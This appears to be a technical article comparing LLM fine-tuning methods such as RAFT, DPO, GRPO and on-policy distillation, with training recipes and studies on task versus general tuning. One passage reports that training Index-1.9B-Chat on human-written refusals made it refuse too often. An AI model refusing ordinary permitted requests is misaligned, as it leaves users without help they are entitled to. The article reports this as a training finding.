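The researchers wrote more variants, sampled answers to them from Llama 3.3 70B, filtered the answers by rejection sampling, and ran SFT on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with those that remained. Qwen's score on the groups rose steadily and passed 45 per cent after 200 steps. SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered it. So filtered answers can help a model follow constraints better when the training prompts resemble the test prompts. Here they were very similar, because the researchers also took the training prompts from IFEval and removed only exact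 duplicates of test prompts. The answers also came from a larger model, whereas RAFT would have used Qwen's own.

They also let a checker choose among several answers at test time, without training. With three samples per prompt, the small Qwen3 4B did better than Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest open model in the study when each model gave one answer. The gains levelled off at about 12 samples. Small models evidently write compliant answers often but not reliably, which is when RAFT should help most. Testing whether a model fits this pattern takes only a few samples per prompt and a program that checks the constraints.

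### What the rejected answers add

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. It answers Canberra 10 per cent of the time, Sydney 50 and Melbourne 30, with 10 per cent left for everything else. RAFT finds a correct sample and raises the probability of Canberra. DPO has a pair that prefers Canberra to Sydney, so it raises one and lowers the other. After one update of the same step size, the probabilities in per cent are:

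| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| After one RAFT update | 29 | 35 | 26 | 10 |
| After one DPO update | 32 | 21 | 35 | 12 |

DPO lowers the probability of Sydney by twice as much as RAFT does. RAFT lowers it only because the probabilities must sum to one, and it lowers the probability of Melbourne for the same reason. But DPO shifts some of Sydney's probability to Melbourne, which is now the most likely answer and appears in none of the preference pairs.

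Tajwar and colleagues tested the effects of sampling from the current policy and of lowering the probability of bad answers in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), using toy problems and language models. They found that methods that do either generally outperform maximum-likelihood training on fixed data. They explain the difference by the errors each kind of method penalises. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(target ‖ model), which is large when the model gives good answers too little probability. The other methods behave more like minimising KL(model ‖ target), which is large when the model gives bad answers too much probability.

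Suppose the target gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time and the model gives it 60 per cent of the time. The first divergence is 0.46 and the second is 1.18, which is larger because the model puts 40 per cent on an answer that should have 1 per cent. Minimising the second divergence therefore puts more pressure on the model to drop the bad answer, and tends to move probability faster.

The benefit of training on rejected answers varies widely between the experiments. Pang and colleagues gained about 8 points from it. But Xiong and Yao's team found that GRPO, which uses rejected answers, beat RAFT++, which doesn't, by only 0.2 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.8 on Llama 3.2 3B. One possible reason is that the team sampled for many iterations from a huge set of problems. With so many correct answers to learn from, the models may have gained little from the wrong ones.

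### What fresh samples add, and why fixed pairs hold DPO back

In the example, another round of sampling would produce Melbourne about a third of the time, so the new pairs would include it. With a fixed dataset, DPO would still arrive at Canberra after one more update on the old pair, because there are few alternatives. A long answer can go wrong in far more ways, and fixed pairs cover only a few of them.

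Fixed pairs are a bigger handicap for DPO when another model wrote them. Ahmadian and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia and LLaMA on pairs that neither model had written. For dialogue, they first ran SFT on the preferred answers, which brings the model closer to the pairs. For summaries, they ran SFT on a separate set of examples, and DPO trailed RAFT most on this task. This fits the explanation, though the summary reward model may simply have been more accurate than the dialogue one.

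Fresh samples also help with hard prompts. Yang and colleagues also trained only on questions that the starting model had answered wrongly in all 128 attempts. These questions made up about 18 per cent of the training data, but training on them alone with GRPO produced about 83 per cent of the gain from the full set.

Questions that the model rarely answers correctly can still teach it something, because sampling continues throughout training. The GRPO run sampled five answers to each question in each of eight passes, or 40 in total. If the model answers a question correctly once in 500 attempts, it has about an 8 per cent chance of producing a correct answer in those 40 samples. Across 1,000 such questions, it would produce a correct answer to about 77, and each success makes the next more likely. It is better to retry prompts without a correct answer in later rounds, because discarding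 them after sampling once may remove the most useful ones.

Training on fresh samples or wrong answers taught the models few new facts in this study. With up to 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the facts that GRPO had helped them recall. Chaudhry found the same with counting, where the starting model solved 98 per cent of a sample of test problems given 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved about 96 per cent. In both studies, training made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally, which suggests checking best-of-*K* accuracy before choosing a method. If 64 samples almost never contain a good answer, RAFT will have almost nothing to train on.

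### Which method suits which conditions

The recommendations below follow from these results. Those for noisy data are the least certain, because no study here compared RAFT and DPO at the same level of noise. Noisy labels are another reason to avoid extra rounds, which made iterative DPO much worse in Zhang and colleagues' test with flipped labels. RAFT would face a similar risk if its reward model had learned from the same labels.

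| Condition | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier, many prompts, and enough compute to sample every round | RAFT, preferably with the RAFT++ loss | RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on mathematics, and plain RAFT at least matched iterative DPO |
| A verifier but only about a hundred prompts | GRPO, or several rounds of RAFT with a limit on answers per prompt | One round of fine-tuning gave almost no gain, and three rounds gave a small one |
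| A verifier, with passing and failing answers already saved | DPO with an SFT term | It beat fine-tuning on the passing answers alone by 8 points |
| No verifier, pairs already collected, no budget for sampling | DPO | RAFT cannot run without new samples and a scorer |
| No verifier, a good reward model, and four or more samples per prompt | RAFT for summaries, either method for dialogue | RAFT's lead was clear only on summaries |
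| No verifier, a good reward model, and only two samples per prompt | DPO for dialogue, RAFT for summaries | DPO was slightly ahead on dialogue, within the margin of error |
| Noisy reward scores | RLOO or a similar method that uses every sample | RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO when the noise was large |
| Noisy preference labels | Offline DPO, after removing doubtful pairs | Further rounds can multiply the errors |

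## Using both methods in one training recipe

RAFT and DPO can use the same scored answers, so the slow part, sampling and scoring, happens only once. If a model writes eight answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them, the best answer can go into an SFT dataset for RAFT, and the best and worst can form a preference pair for DPO.

### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta trained Llama 3, its open model family of 2024, with both methods. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on Ai2's models, outline the recipe in a 2026 conversation for Interconnects, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. In each of six rounds, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers per prompt, kept the best, ran SFT on them and then ran DPO. The best models of each round seeded the next. Meta used the reward model only to filter answers and did no online reinforcement learning.

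The SFT step in each of these rounds is a round of RAFT. Putting this step before DPO makes sense because it gives DPO a reference model that already assigns reasonably high probability to good answers. Running SFT last would probably undo some of DPO's effect, since SFT on correct solutions also made incorrect ones more likely in Pang and colleagues' experiment. DPO then helps the next round of RAFT, since a better model generates better answers to choose from.

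Ai2's Tülu 3 (November 2024) reduced this to a single pass of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifier rewards. Lambert says Ai2 wanted to beat Llama 3's results but couldn't scale up its organisation to run such a complicated process.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

Ai2 used the same three stages for Olmo 3 in 2025, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give scores after each one. The family includes Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, SFT used about 2.2 million prompts, DPO 260,000 and reinforcement learning 172,000. These are the Instruct scores in per cent, with AlpacaEval corrected for length:

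| Olmo 3 Instruct | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B after SFT | 81.7 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| 7B after DPO | 82.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 |
| 7B after reinforcement learning | 85.6 | 32.3 | 40.9 |
| 32B after SFT | 87.7 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
| 32B after DPO | 87.3 | 36.3 | 69.7 |
| 32B after reinforcement learning | 88.8 | 39.7 | 59.8 |

(Another table in the paper puts the 7B model's final IFEval score at 85.8.)

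In this recipe's 7B model, DPO did far more to make answers appeal to a judge than to make them obey checkable constraints. It doubled the AlpacaEval win rate but raised IFEval by only 0.3 points, fewer than two of its 541 prompts. The IFBench gain of 1.9 points is about six prompts out of 300, so it could be chance. Reinforcement learning then removed a fifth of the remaining IFEval failures and slightly lowered the AlpacaEval win rate.

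That conclusion doesn't apply to every recipe. In the 32B model, DPO raised IFBench by 6.6 points, more than reinforcement learning did. In Tülu 3, DPO had raised IFEval from 72.8 to 81.1. Olmo 3's SFT data included about 137,000 prompts with precise constraints, and SFT alone took the 7B model to 81.7 on IFEval, which probably left DPO less to add. DPO also changed more than style, raising the 7B model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65.1 to 79.6.

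### Why DPO did so little for constraints

The way Ai2 built its preference pairs explains part of the result. Many of them follow the delta-learning approach of Geng and colleagues, with an answer from Qwen3 32B as chosen and one from Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. With reasoning turned on, as in the Think models' pairs, the larger model scores 87.4 per cent on IFEval and the smaller one 62.3. If the two succeed independently, only the chosen answer complies in 33 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected answer complies in another 8 per cent. In the remaining 59 per cent, both answers pass or both fail, so the model learns little about constraints from these pairs and mostly picks up other differences between the larger model's answers and the smaller one's.

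The Think models' scores are consistent with this. DPO lowered IFEval from 77.9 to 75.9 in the 7B version and from 83.7 to 82.3 in the 32B version. In a development run for the 7B Instruct model, training on pairs from the two Qwen models lowered IFEval from 83.2 to 78.6. Adding pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised it to 83.0, and the combination had the best average over nine tests.

In the reinforcement learning stage, a program gave a reward of 1 only if an answer met every constraint. The table therefore compares two kinds of label as much as two training methods. A team with a verifier could make DPO pairs from passing and failing answers instead. Lambert expects DPO on verifiable rewards to work, but says researchers find the idea less intellectually appealing.

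The constraints in Ai2's reinforcement learning prompts came partly from IFEval's templates, so IFBench is the fairer test of this stage. The 32B Think model's IFBench score rose from 34.4 to 47.6, and then to 68.1 after Ai2 continued the run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extra 21 days took about 113,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $226,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

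### What DPO adds before reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning follows anyway, a developer might skip DPO. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7B Think model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Stages | Average of ten tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 |
| All three | 74.1 | 82.3 |

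Leaving out DPO lowered the average score by 2.2 points, and leaving out reinforcement learning lowered it by 1.4. Each figure comes from one run, so it is uncertain which omission hurt more. On IFEval alone, going through DPO first didn't improve the model's score after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, which isn't in the average, the model that had gone through DPO stayed ahead throughout reinforcement learning.

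DPO may help partly because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes writes. The DPO model solved more competition mathematics problems than the SFT model when each had up to 32 attempts per problem, even though the DPO model's entropy was lower. So lower entropy doesn't always mean that a model can solve fewer problems.

DPO on the preference pairs raised the average score of a development version of the Think model from 70.3 to 72.9, while SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 64.5. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned from better examples, so it had nothing to gain from imitating these answers.

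The DPO checkpoint with the highest score was not the best one to start reinforcement learning from. In a fifth of the pairs in Ai2's raw preference data, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the 7B model ended up better after reinforcement learning, and training was steadier. Answers in that stage were limited to 8,000 tokens, and the researchers think a more concise model made better use of the limit. As with choosing an SFT model for DPO, a short trial of the next stage is a better guide to which checkpoint to use than the current score.

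### Recipes built around reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) relied on reinforcement learning for most of its improvement, but kept a form of RAFT. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek first ran SFT on a small "cold-start" dataset, then reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, then SFT on rejection-sampled answers, and finally more reinforcement learning. The rejection sampling works as in RAFT, except that the answers come from a model that reinforcement learning has already improved. Fine-tuning on the best answers consolidates what that model learned before the final stage.

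Later recipes do this with several specialists. For V3.2 (December 2025), DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train six models, one per domain, combined them by running SFT on their answers, and finished with GRPO on all the domains together. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) follows a similar plan with three specialists.

Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2 (January 2026) combined its specialists in a different way, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A general model, the student, writes its own answer to a prompt. The specialist for that domain, the teacher, then supplies its probabilities for each next token of that answer, and training minimises

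$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}(x)}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

If the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at one position, and the teacher gives them 90 and 10, the divergence there is 0.31. It falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Distillation provides a target for every token, while RAFT provides only one score for the whole answer. Because the student wrote the answer, the training also covers the student's own mistakes.

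Interconnects gives three reasons why developers began training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. First, reinforcement learning had become expensive, and a single run on mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually improves one while making another worse. Second, specialists are cheap to make, and separate teams can build them in parallel. Third, researchers had learned more about how to do on-policy distillation. DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) each use more than ten specialists.

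The method has its own difficulties. NVIDIA found that it could not combine teachers well if their training had differed too much, possibly because a student with other SFT data writes answers that the teacher finds unfamiliar. NVIDIA also measured how much of each teacher's advantage the student picked up:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

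A student that rises from 60 to 75 when its teacher scores 80 has closed 75 per cent of the initial gap. Timbers interprets NVIDIA's results as showing that the student still fell clearly short of the teacher on most tests.

None of these recipes includes DPO. Timbers says it began to disappear from the leading recipes with DeepSeek-R1, as developers turned preferences into a reward for reinforcement learning instead. Lambert explains this by saying that DPO is most useful for fixing problems left by SFT on other models' answers. Olmo 3 learned largely from Qwen and DeepSeek outputs, which differ a lot from what its base model would write. A laboratory that generates SFT data with its own models has fewer such problems to fix. Timbers suspects fashion also plays a part, since NVIDIA reported large gains from an older style of preference training in Nemotron 3 Super.

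The evidence for this trend comes only from developers that publish their recipes. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, note that the full development process is not public for many of the best models. Outsiders can't tell whether a closed laboratory still uses DPO or rejection-sampled SFT without knowing which training stages it runs.

### Smaller models that still use DPO

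DPO remains common in smaller open models. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues used SFT and DPO, but no reinforcement learning, to train their own LLM-jp-4 models, even though these models reason before answering. LLM-jp-4 is a Japanese model family from October 2026, with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

Mistral's Ministral 3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, use online DPO. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes sampling two answers per prompt from the current model and having a reward model estimate the probability *p* that the first is better. The loss uses this probability in place of a yes-or-no label. Leaving aside some rescaling, it is

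$$-\,p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

where *m* is the first answer's implicit reward minus the second's. Unlike DPO with one hard label per pair, this loss has a minimum, where σ(*m*) = *p*. With *p* = 0.8, training stops pushing the answers apart at a margin of 1.39. Mistral also marks any answer that gets stuck in an endless loop as the loser. A fixed dataset might contain no such answers, so offline DPO could not correct the fault. Mistral reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO. For the reasoning versions, it runs online DPO last, after GRPO, to improve conversation.

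A third example is Index-1.9B-Chat, from the Chinese video site Bilibili. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe training it with SFT and then DPO on more than 100,000 pairs. The report dates from July 2026, but the model's download page, Index Team's *Index-1.9B-Chat* (2024), was online by June 2024, so the recipe is weak evidence of current practice. Its results resemble Olmo 3's. On a three-point scale, DPO raised the writing score from 2.47 to 2.59 but instruction following only from 2.14 to 2.18. Knowledge fell from 2.22 to 2.12, which the report describes as essentially unchanged, although the drop is larger than every gain except writing's. The test had only about 300 prompts, so none of these differences is certain.

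Bilibili's team found that using human-written refusals as the chosen answers made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. They got better results by telling the SFT model to refuse and using its own wording, which it was already likely to produce.

### Choosing stages on a small budget

Reinforcement learning is the first stage to drop because it uses the most computing. Ai2's figures for the 32B Think model work out at about 27,000 GPU-hours for the first reinforcement learning run, compared with 9,200 for one SFT run and at most 1,200 for one DPO run. Sampling took about five times as much computing as the training itself. Even the 7B version needed a week on five machines, or about 6,700 GPU-hours if each had eight GPUs. A model that writes short answers would need less.

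DPO can take very little compute by comparison. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which borrowed Olmo 3's DPO settings, each run took five hours on six GPUs. The researchers had cut the maximum length to about 2,000 tokens, which made training nine times faster and still left 87 per cent of responses complete. There is also little need for an enormous dataset, since the AlpacaEval score in Ai2's tests stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

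The right β for DPO depends on whether the training code sums log-probabilities over an answer or averages them, so anyone copying Olmo 3's settings should be careful with it. *WildTrace* (2026), which repeats the 7B Instruct model's training stages, lists β = 5, fifty times the usual value. For two answers of 200 tokens each, β = 5 on the average is equivalent to 0.025 on the sum.

Reinforcement learning raised the 7B Instruct model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 23.5 to 44.3, so dropping it is a poor choice for a model that has to do mathematics. For checkable constraints, a substitute that takes less compute is to run RAFT with a verifier and then DPO on passing and failing answers from the same samples. With eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts, each round requires 40,000 generated answers. Ai2 did not test this substitute, but RAFT++ came close to GRPO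 on mathematics, so the substitute is worth trying first.

If sampling is also too expensive, a team can skip RAFT and run DPO on pairs of responses from a larger and a smaller open model. Using open models can also avoid a legal problem. The LLM-jp-4 team refuses to train on outputs from GPT, Claude or Llama because their terms restrict such use or may conflict with an open release, but it accepts outputs from models with ordinary open-source licences, such as Qwen3 32B.

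SFT should be the last stage a team cuts. Feng and Yang (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* that DPO added only a little to strong SFT in a model the size of GPT-2. Two narrow tasks on such a small model are weak evidence, but the Olmo 3 results also depend on good SFT. A team that can't afford SFT can start from someone else's SFT model. Ai2 has released Olmo 3's checkpoints from every stage, so the team could download the SFT version and spend its whole budget on DPO.

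## Where general instruction tuning falls short in specialised work

The recipes in the last section aim to produce a model that can handle any request, but a hospital or an insurer usually wants one that does a few tasks the way that organisation does them. Diao, Pan and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LMFlow*, a paper on an open-source training toolkit, that most general models have "a significant shortcoming" in specialised domains and on specific tasks, and so need domain- and task-aware fine-tuning. They belong to the group that devised RAFT, which the toolkit includes.

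Domain tuning trains a model in a field, such as medicine, while task tuning trains it to do one job, such as answering a certain kind of exam question. The evidence is much better for task tuning than for domain tuning.

Diao and colleagues' own experiment is an example. They fine-tuned LLaMA-33B on the training questions of two medical tests, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, which took about 16 hours on one eight-GPU server. They also tested it on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions that it had not trained on. Accuracy is in per cent:

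| | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B before tuning | 1.8 | 30.3 | 43.4 |
| LLaMA-33B after tuning | 74.0 | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 63.9 | 44.7 | 57.0 |

The tuned model beat ChatGPT on the two tests it had trained for and lost on the third, although all three require medical knowledge. The baseline is also weak. PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, so guessing would score far more than the untuned model's 1.8 per cent. That model must have failed mostly by not giving a usable answer. LLaMA was a base model, so any SFT would probably have produced much of the gain on PubMedQA. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model that already follows instructions needs more tuning.

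### What general tuning teaches

General tuning may add very little knowledge, which is one reason to expect it to fall short in specialised work. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. To test this, *LIMA* collected 1,000 examples with varied questions but a consistent style of answer. If the hypothesis is right, no amount of general tuning will supply facts about a specialised field that pretraining left out. But when the model already has the knowledge, a small amount of task tuning should be enough to bring it out.

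In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and other copies each on 1,000 examples of a single task. On school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the mathematics copy 46.5. On questions that take several steps to answer, the LIMA copy scored 21 and the copy tuned for that task scored 36.

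When GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers by preference, it chose the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24 per cent, even though the LIMA copy got 85 per cent of the problems wrong. Conversational style evidently influenced its choices more than correctness did. Choosing between the two models by win rate would therefore have favoured the less accurate one.

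Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 task examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. They call the superficial alignment hypothesis an over-simplification at best. However, they started from a base model, and their general dataset of 1,000 conversations is tiny by current standards. Today's instruction-tuned models have already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so this result applies best to tasks that are rare in public training data.

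Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that neither side had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and proposes measuring how long a program must be to get good performance from a model. By this measure, post-training made strong performance much easier to reach, because far shorter programs were enough.

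*Represented but misread* (2026) looked for the same thing inside models. In one test, the models' internal states held readily available information about who had written a text, but their answers did not use it. A small number of labelled examples then shifted the answers in whichever direction the labels implied, but changed little in how the models represented the text. This may be why a few hundred labels can teach a model an organisation's rules. The model would already represent the relevant difference between two cases, and would learn from the labels which answer to give in each. The change was not confined to the last stages of processing, though. Post-training could also make a judgement considerably better or worse.

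### What general raters miss

Preference training can't correct a model's weaknesses in a specialised field if the people or models comparing its answers don't know that field. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the same models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.

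"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" gives the example of a question about two reinforcement learning algorithms. The imitation model's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it was completely wrong. A rater who doesn't know the algorithms can judge the answer only by its layout and confident tone.

Gudibande and colleagues also tried imitating ChatGPT on one task, using about 6,000 generated questions and answers about facts found in Wikipedia. This worked far better than imitating it broadly, and accuracy quickly approached ChatGPT's. Some of that gain may come from learning to give the short answers that the test's exact-match scoring requires, but a model tuned for a specific task needs to learn the required form anyway.

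### An insurer's claim codes

Suppose an insurer sorts home claims using 400 private codes. W12 means a sudden escape of water, W14 a gradual one, and L03 damage that a third party is liable for. A customer writes that water from the flat upstairs has been staining the ceiling for weeks.

Without the codebook, a general model can't produce the right code, because the codes don't appear in any public text. It will probably write a helpful paragraph about water damage instead. With the codebook in its prompt, it will choose W14 because the leak is gradual, but the insurer's staff would choose L03, because they have always coded leaks from neighbours by who pays. Nobody wrote this rule down, because new employees learn it in their first week.

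General preference data would make things worse. An outside rater comparing "W14, because the leak was gradual" with a bare "L03" will prefer the first answer because it gives a sensible reason, even if "L03" is correct.

Now suppose that 800 of every 1,000 claims follow the codebook and 200 depend on unwritten rules like this one. A model that gets 95 per cent of the first group right and 10 per cent of the second scores 78 per cent overall. A better general model that raises the first figure to 99 per cent scores 81. If someone writes down enough of the rules to cover half of the second group, and the original model applies them correctly 90 per cent of the time, the score rises to 86, so the insurer gains more from writing down its rules than from upgrading the model.

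Fine-tuning on past claims can also teach rules that the staff follow but can't state, though it needs enough examples of each. If the insurer has 2,000 past claims, that averages five per code. A few codes will account for most of the claims, so many of the others will have no examples.

### Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report that general tuning can lower scores. They gave base models and their instruction-tuned versions 20 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With no worked examples in the prompt, the Llama 3 70B base model solved 90.8 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while its instruction-tuned version solved 58.2 per cent. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base model led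 by 6.78 points, and base models did better in six of the eight pairs.

The two kinds of model did not get equal chances. Each base model's 20 attempts began with different first tokens, so they varied a lot. The instruction-tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which gives nearly the same answer every time. If a model solves a problem on half its attempts, 20 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, but 20 copies of a single attempt will be right only half the time. The instruction-tuned models also had to write their answers in a structured format, while a second model extracted the base models' answers from free text.

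The MedCalc scores suggest that lucky guesses mattered too. The smallest base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 93 per cent of the diagnosis questions but only 10 per cent of the dosage questions. Diagnosis questions mostly ask for a score on a short whole-number scale, so 20 varied guesses will often include the right one. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which looks like an error in the data because the models come from different developers.

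The gap on GSM8K for Llama 3 70B shrank to 3.9 points when the prompt included eight worked examples. So these results are better evidence that instruction-tuned models are sensitive to prompts and sampling than that they have lost ability. Munjal and colleagues also did no task tuning, so they could not show that specialised work needs it.

### Small models before and after task tuning

The harmful-content study by Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), *From Specialization to Generalization*, is a more direct test, because it compares one instruction-tuned model with and without task tuning. The researchers combined 36 English datasets on hate speech and related content, with about 650,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on them. This took about a day on one GPU. They also trained versions that left out the dataset under test. These are some of the scores, mostly averages of the F1 for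 each label:

| Test | Prompted | Tuned without this dataset | Tuned on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tests | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| OffensEval A (is the post offensive?) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| EDOS C (which detailed type of sexism?) | 20.2 | 27.6 | 51.8 |
| HatEval B (is the post targeted, and is it aggressive?) | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| OffensEval B (is the insult targeted?) | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |

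Tuning raised the average score by 19.9 points, but by only 6 when the model had not trained on the dataset being tested. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how each dataset's annotators used their labels. The insurer's problem also appears in these public datasets. In three of them, annotators marked whether a post is targeted. The labels are split almost evenly in HatEval's training data, but 85 to 15 and 88 to 12 in the other two, so a model can't learn one dataset's labels from another's.

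The tuned model also beat the commercial general model GPT5-mini, which averaged 55.3. But Edman and colleagues say they did not optimise their prompts, which contained no definitions or annotation guidelines. An insurer that left its codebook out of the prompt would get similarly poor results. The fully tuned model, however, got worse at classifying posts in other languages, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged only 29.4, partly because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no" when asked to.

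A second comparison, in *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026), used a stronger general model and clearer instructions. The task was to decide when a chatbot should ask a user to clarify a question. The 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 was right 64.8 per cent of the time with prompting alone and 96.6 per cent after fine-tuning on about 3,500 examples. GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted with the same rules, scored 73.1 per cent, and the older GPT-4o scored 79.4 per cent.

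About 73 per cent of the test questions needed no clarification, so a program that never asked would have done as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. That model caught 93 per cent of the ambiguous questions but also asked about more than half of those that only looked ambiguous. A company might reasonably want a chatbot to behave that way, and the low score shows only that the model's threshold for asking differed from the annotators'. The test also favours tuning, because the researchers chose misleading questions that another prompted model had intended to be ambiguous but were not. Still, another fine-tuned Granite model of similar size outperformed the prompted models on banking and telecommunications questions, although its training data covered neither subject.

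### Specialists that lose to general models

Tuning a model on a field's text doesn't guarantee better work in that field. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. The general model scored 76.1 per cent at choosing the right definition of a medical term and the medical model scored 74.1, a difference that could be chance. The general model scored 58.8 per cent and the medical model 53.1 at deciding whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon that a layperson would not understand, where guessing would score 50.

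In 367 of the 368 cases where only the medical model was wrong, it had marked an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. It was also overconfident. Keng and Sun then adjusted only how strongly each of the model's internal components affected its answers, and this raised its score from 53.1 to 56.1. So the model seems to have retained its knowledge but put too much weight on signs that a word was medical.

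Keng and Sun compared only one pair of models, and they acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of medical tuning from the effect of how UltraMedical's developers did it. UltraMedical was also not trained to spot words that confuse patients. Like the LLaMA model that lost to ChatGPT on MedQA, it was tuned for medicine but not for the task it was tested on.

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in peer review. It tested 11 general models and eight models fine-tuned on reviews. Each model was given the authors' account of what was new in a paper and asked to assess the paper's novelty. The best specialists had only a small advantage. With no examples in the prompt, the specialist SEA-S covered 25.8 per cent of the points that human reviewers had made, and GPT-4o covered 23.3 per cent. Another specialist, Reviewer2, covered 4.1 per cent and often failed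 to follow the instructions, probably because its developers had trained it on one fixed kind of prompt.

Wu and colleagues write that specialist models generally beat general models of a similar size, but not all their figures support this. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the general Qwen3 covered 20.0 per cent of the reviewers' points, while the specialists CycleReviewer and Llama-OpenReviewer covered 15.8 and 6.0 per cent. The automatic scores are also imperfect. Human reviewers scored lower on relevance than 15 of the 19 models because they didn't repeat the authors' claims. The loss of general instruction following is more worrying, since a specialist that follows only one prompt is hard to use for anything else.

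General models also beat specialised ones in earlier cases. In 2023, Microsoft researchers used a prompting method called Medprompt to raise GPT-4's score on MedQA to 90.2 per cent, above the 86.5 per cent of Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had been fine-tuned for medicine. In finance, GPT-4 answered questions about company reports better than BloombergGPT, a model trained partly on Bloomberg's own financial text. GPT-4 was probably a much stronger model to begin with, so neither case shows that tuning is useless. Medprompt also relied on labelled data, because it searched the training set for questions similar to each new one and put them in the prompt.

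### Prompts against trained classifiers in late 2026

The broadest recent test covers classification, where a model chooses from fixed labels such as claim codes. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the prediction method in each of 24 published papers with Jev, a general "decision model". Given a text and a question, Jev returns a probability for each possible answer, with no training on the task. The researchers wrote its prompts from each paper's label definitions.

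Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all eight where the published method had not been trained on the paper's labels, but only four of the 38 where it had. Jev fell short on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. The one closest to the insurer's case has 1,154 codes for medical device problems. Jev scored 32.9 on it, compared with 43.0 for the original paper's prompted language model and 54.0 for its trained model. Private codes would be harder still, since they could not have been in any general model's pretraining data.

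These shares would differ for another set of papers, because Šuppa and Kopčan chose 15 of the 24 as likely hard cases. But other models show a similar pattern. When grouped by how they compared with the published results, decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft fell into the same group as Jev on 37 to 41 of the 45 test sets they were run on.

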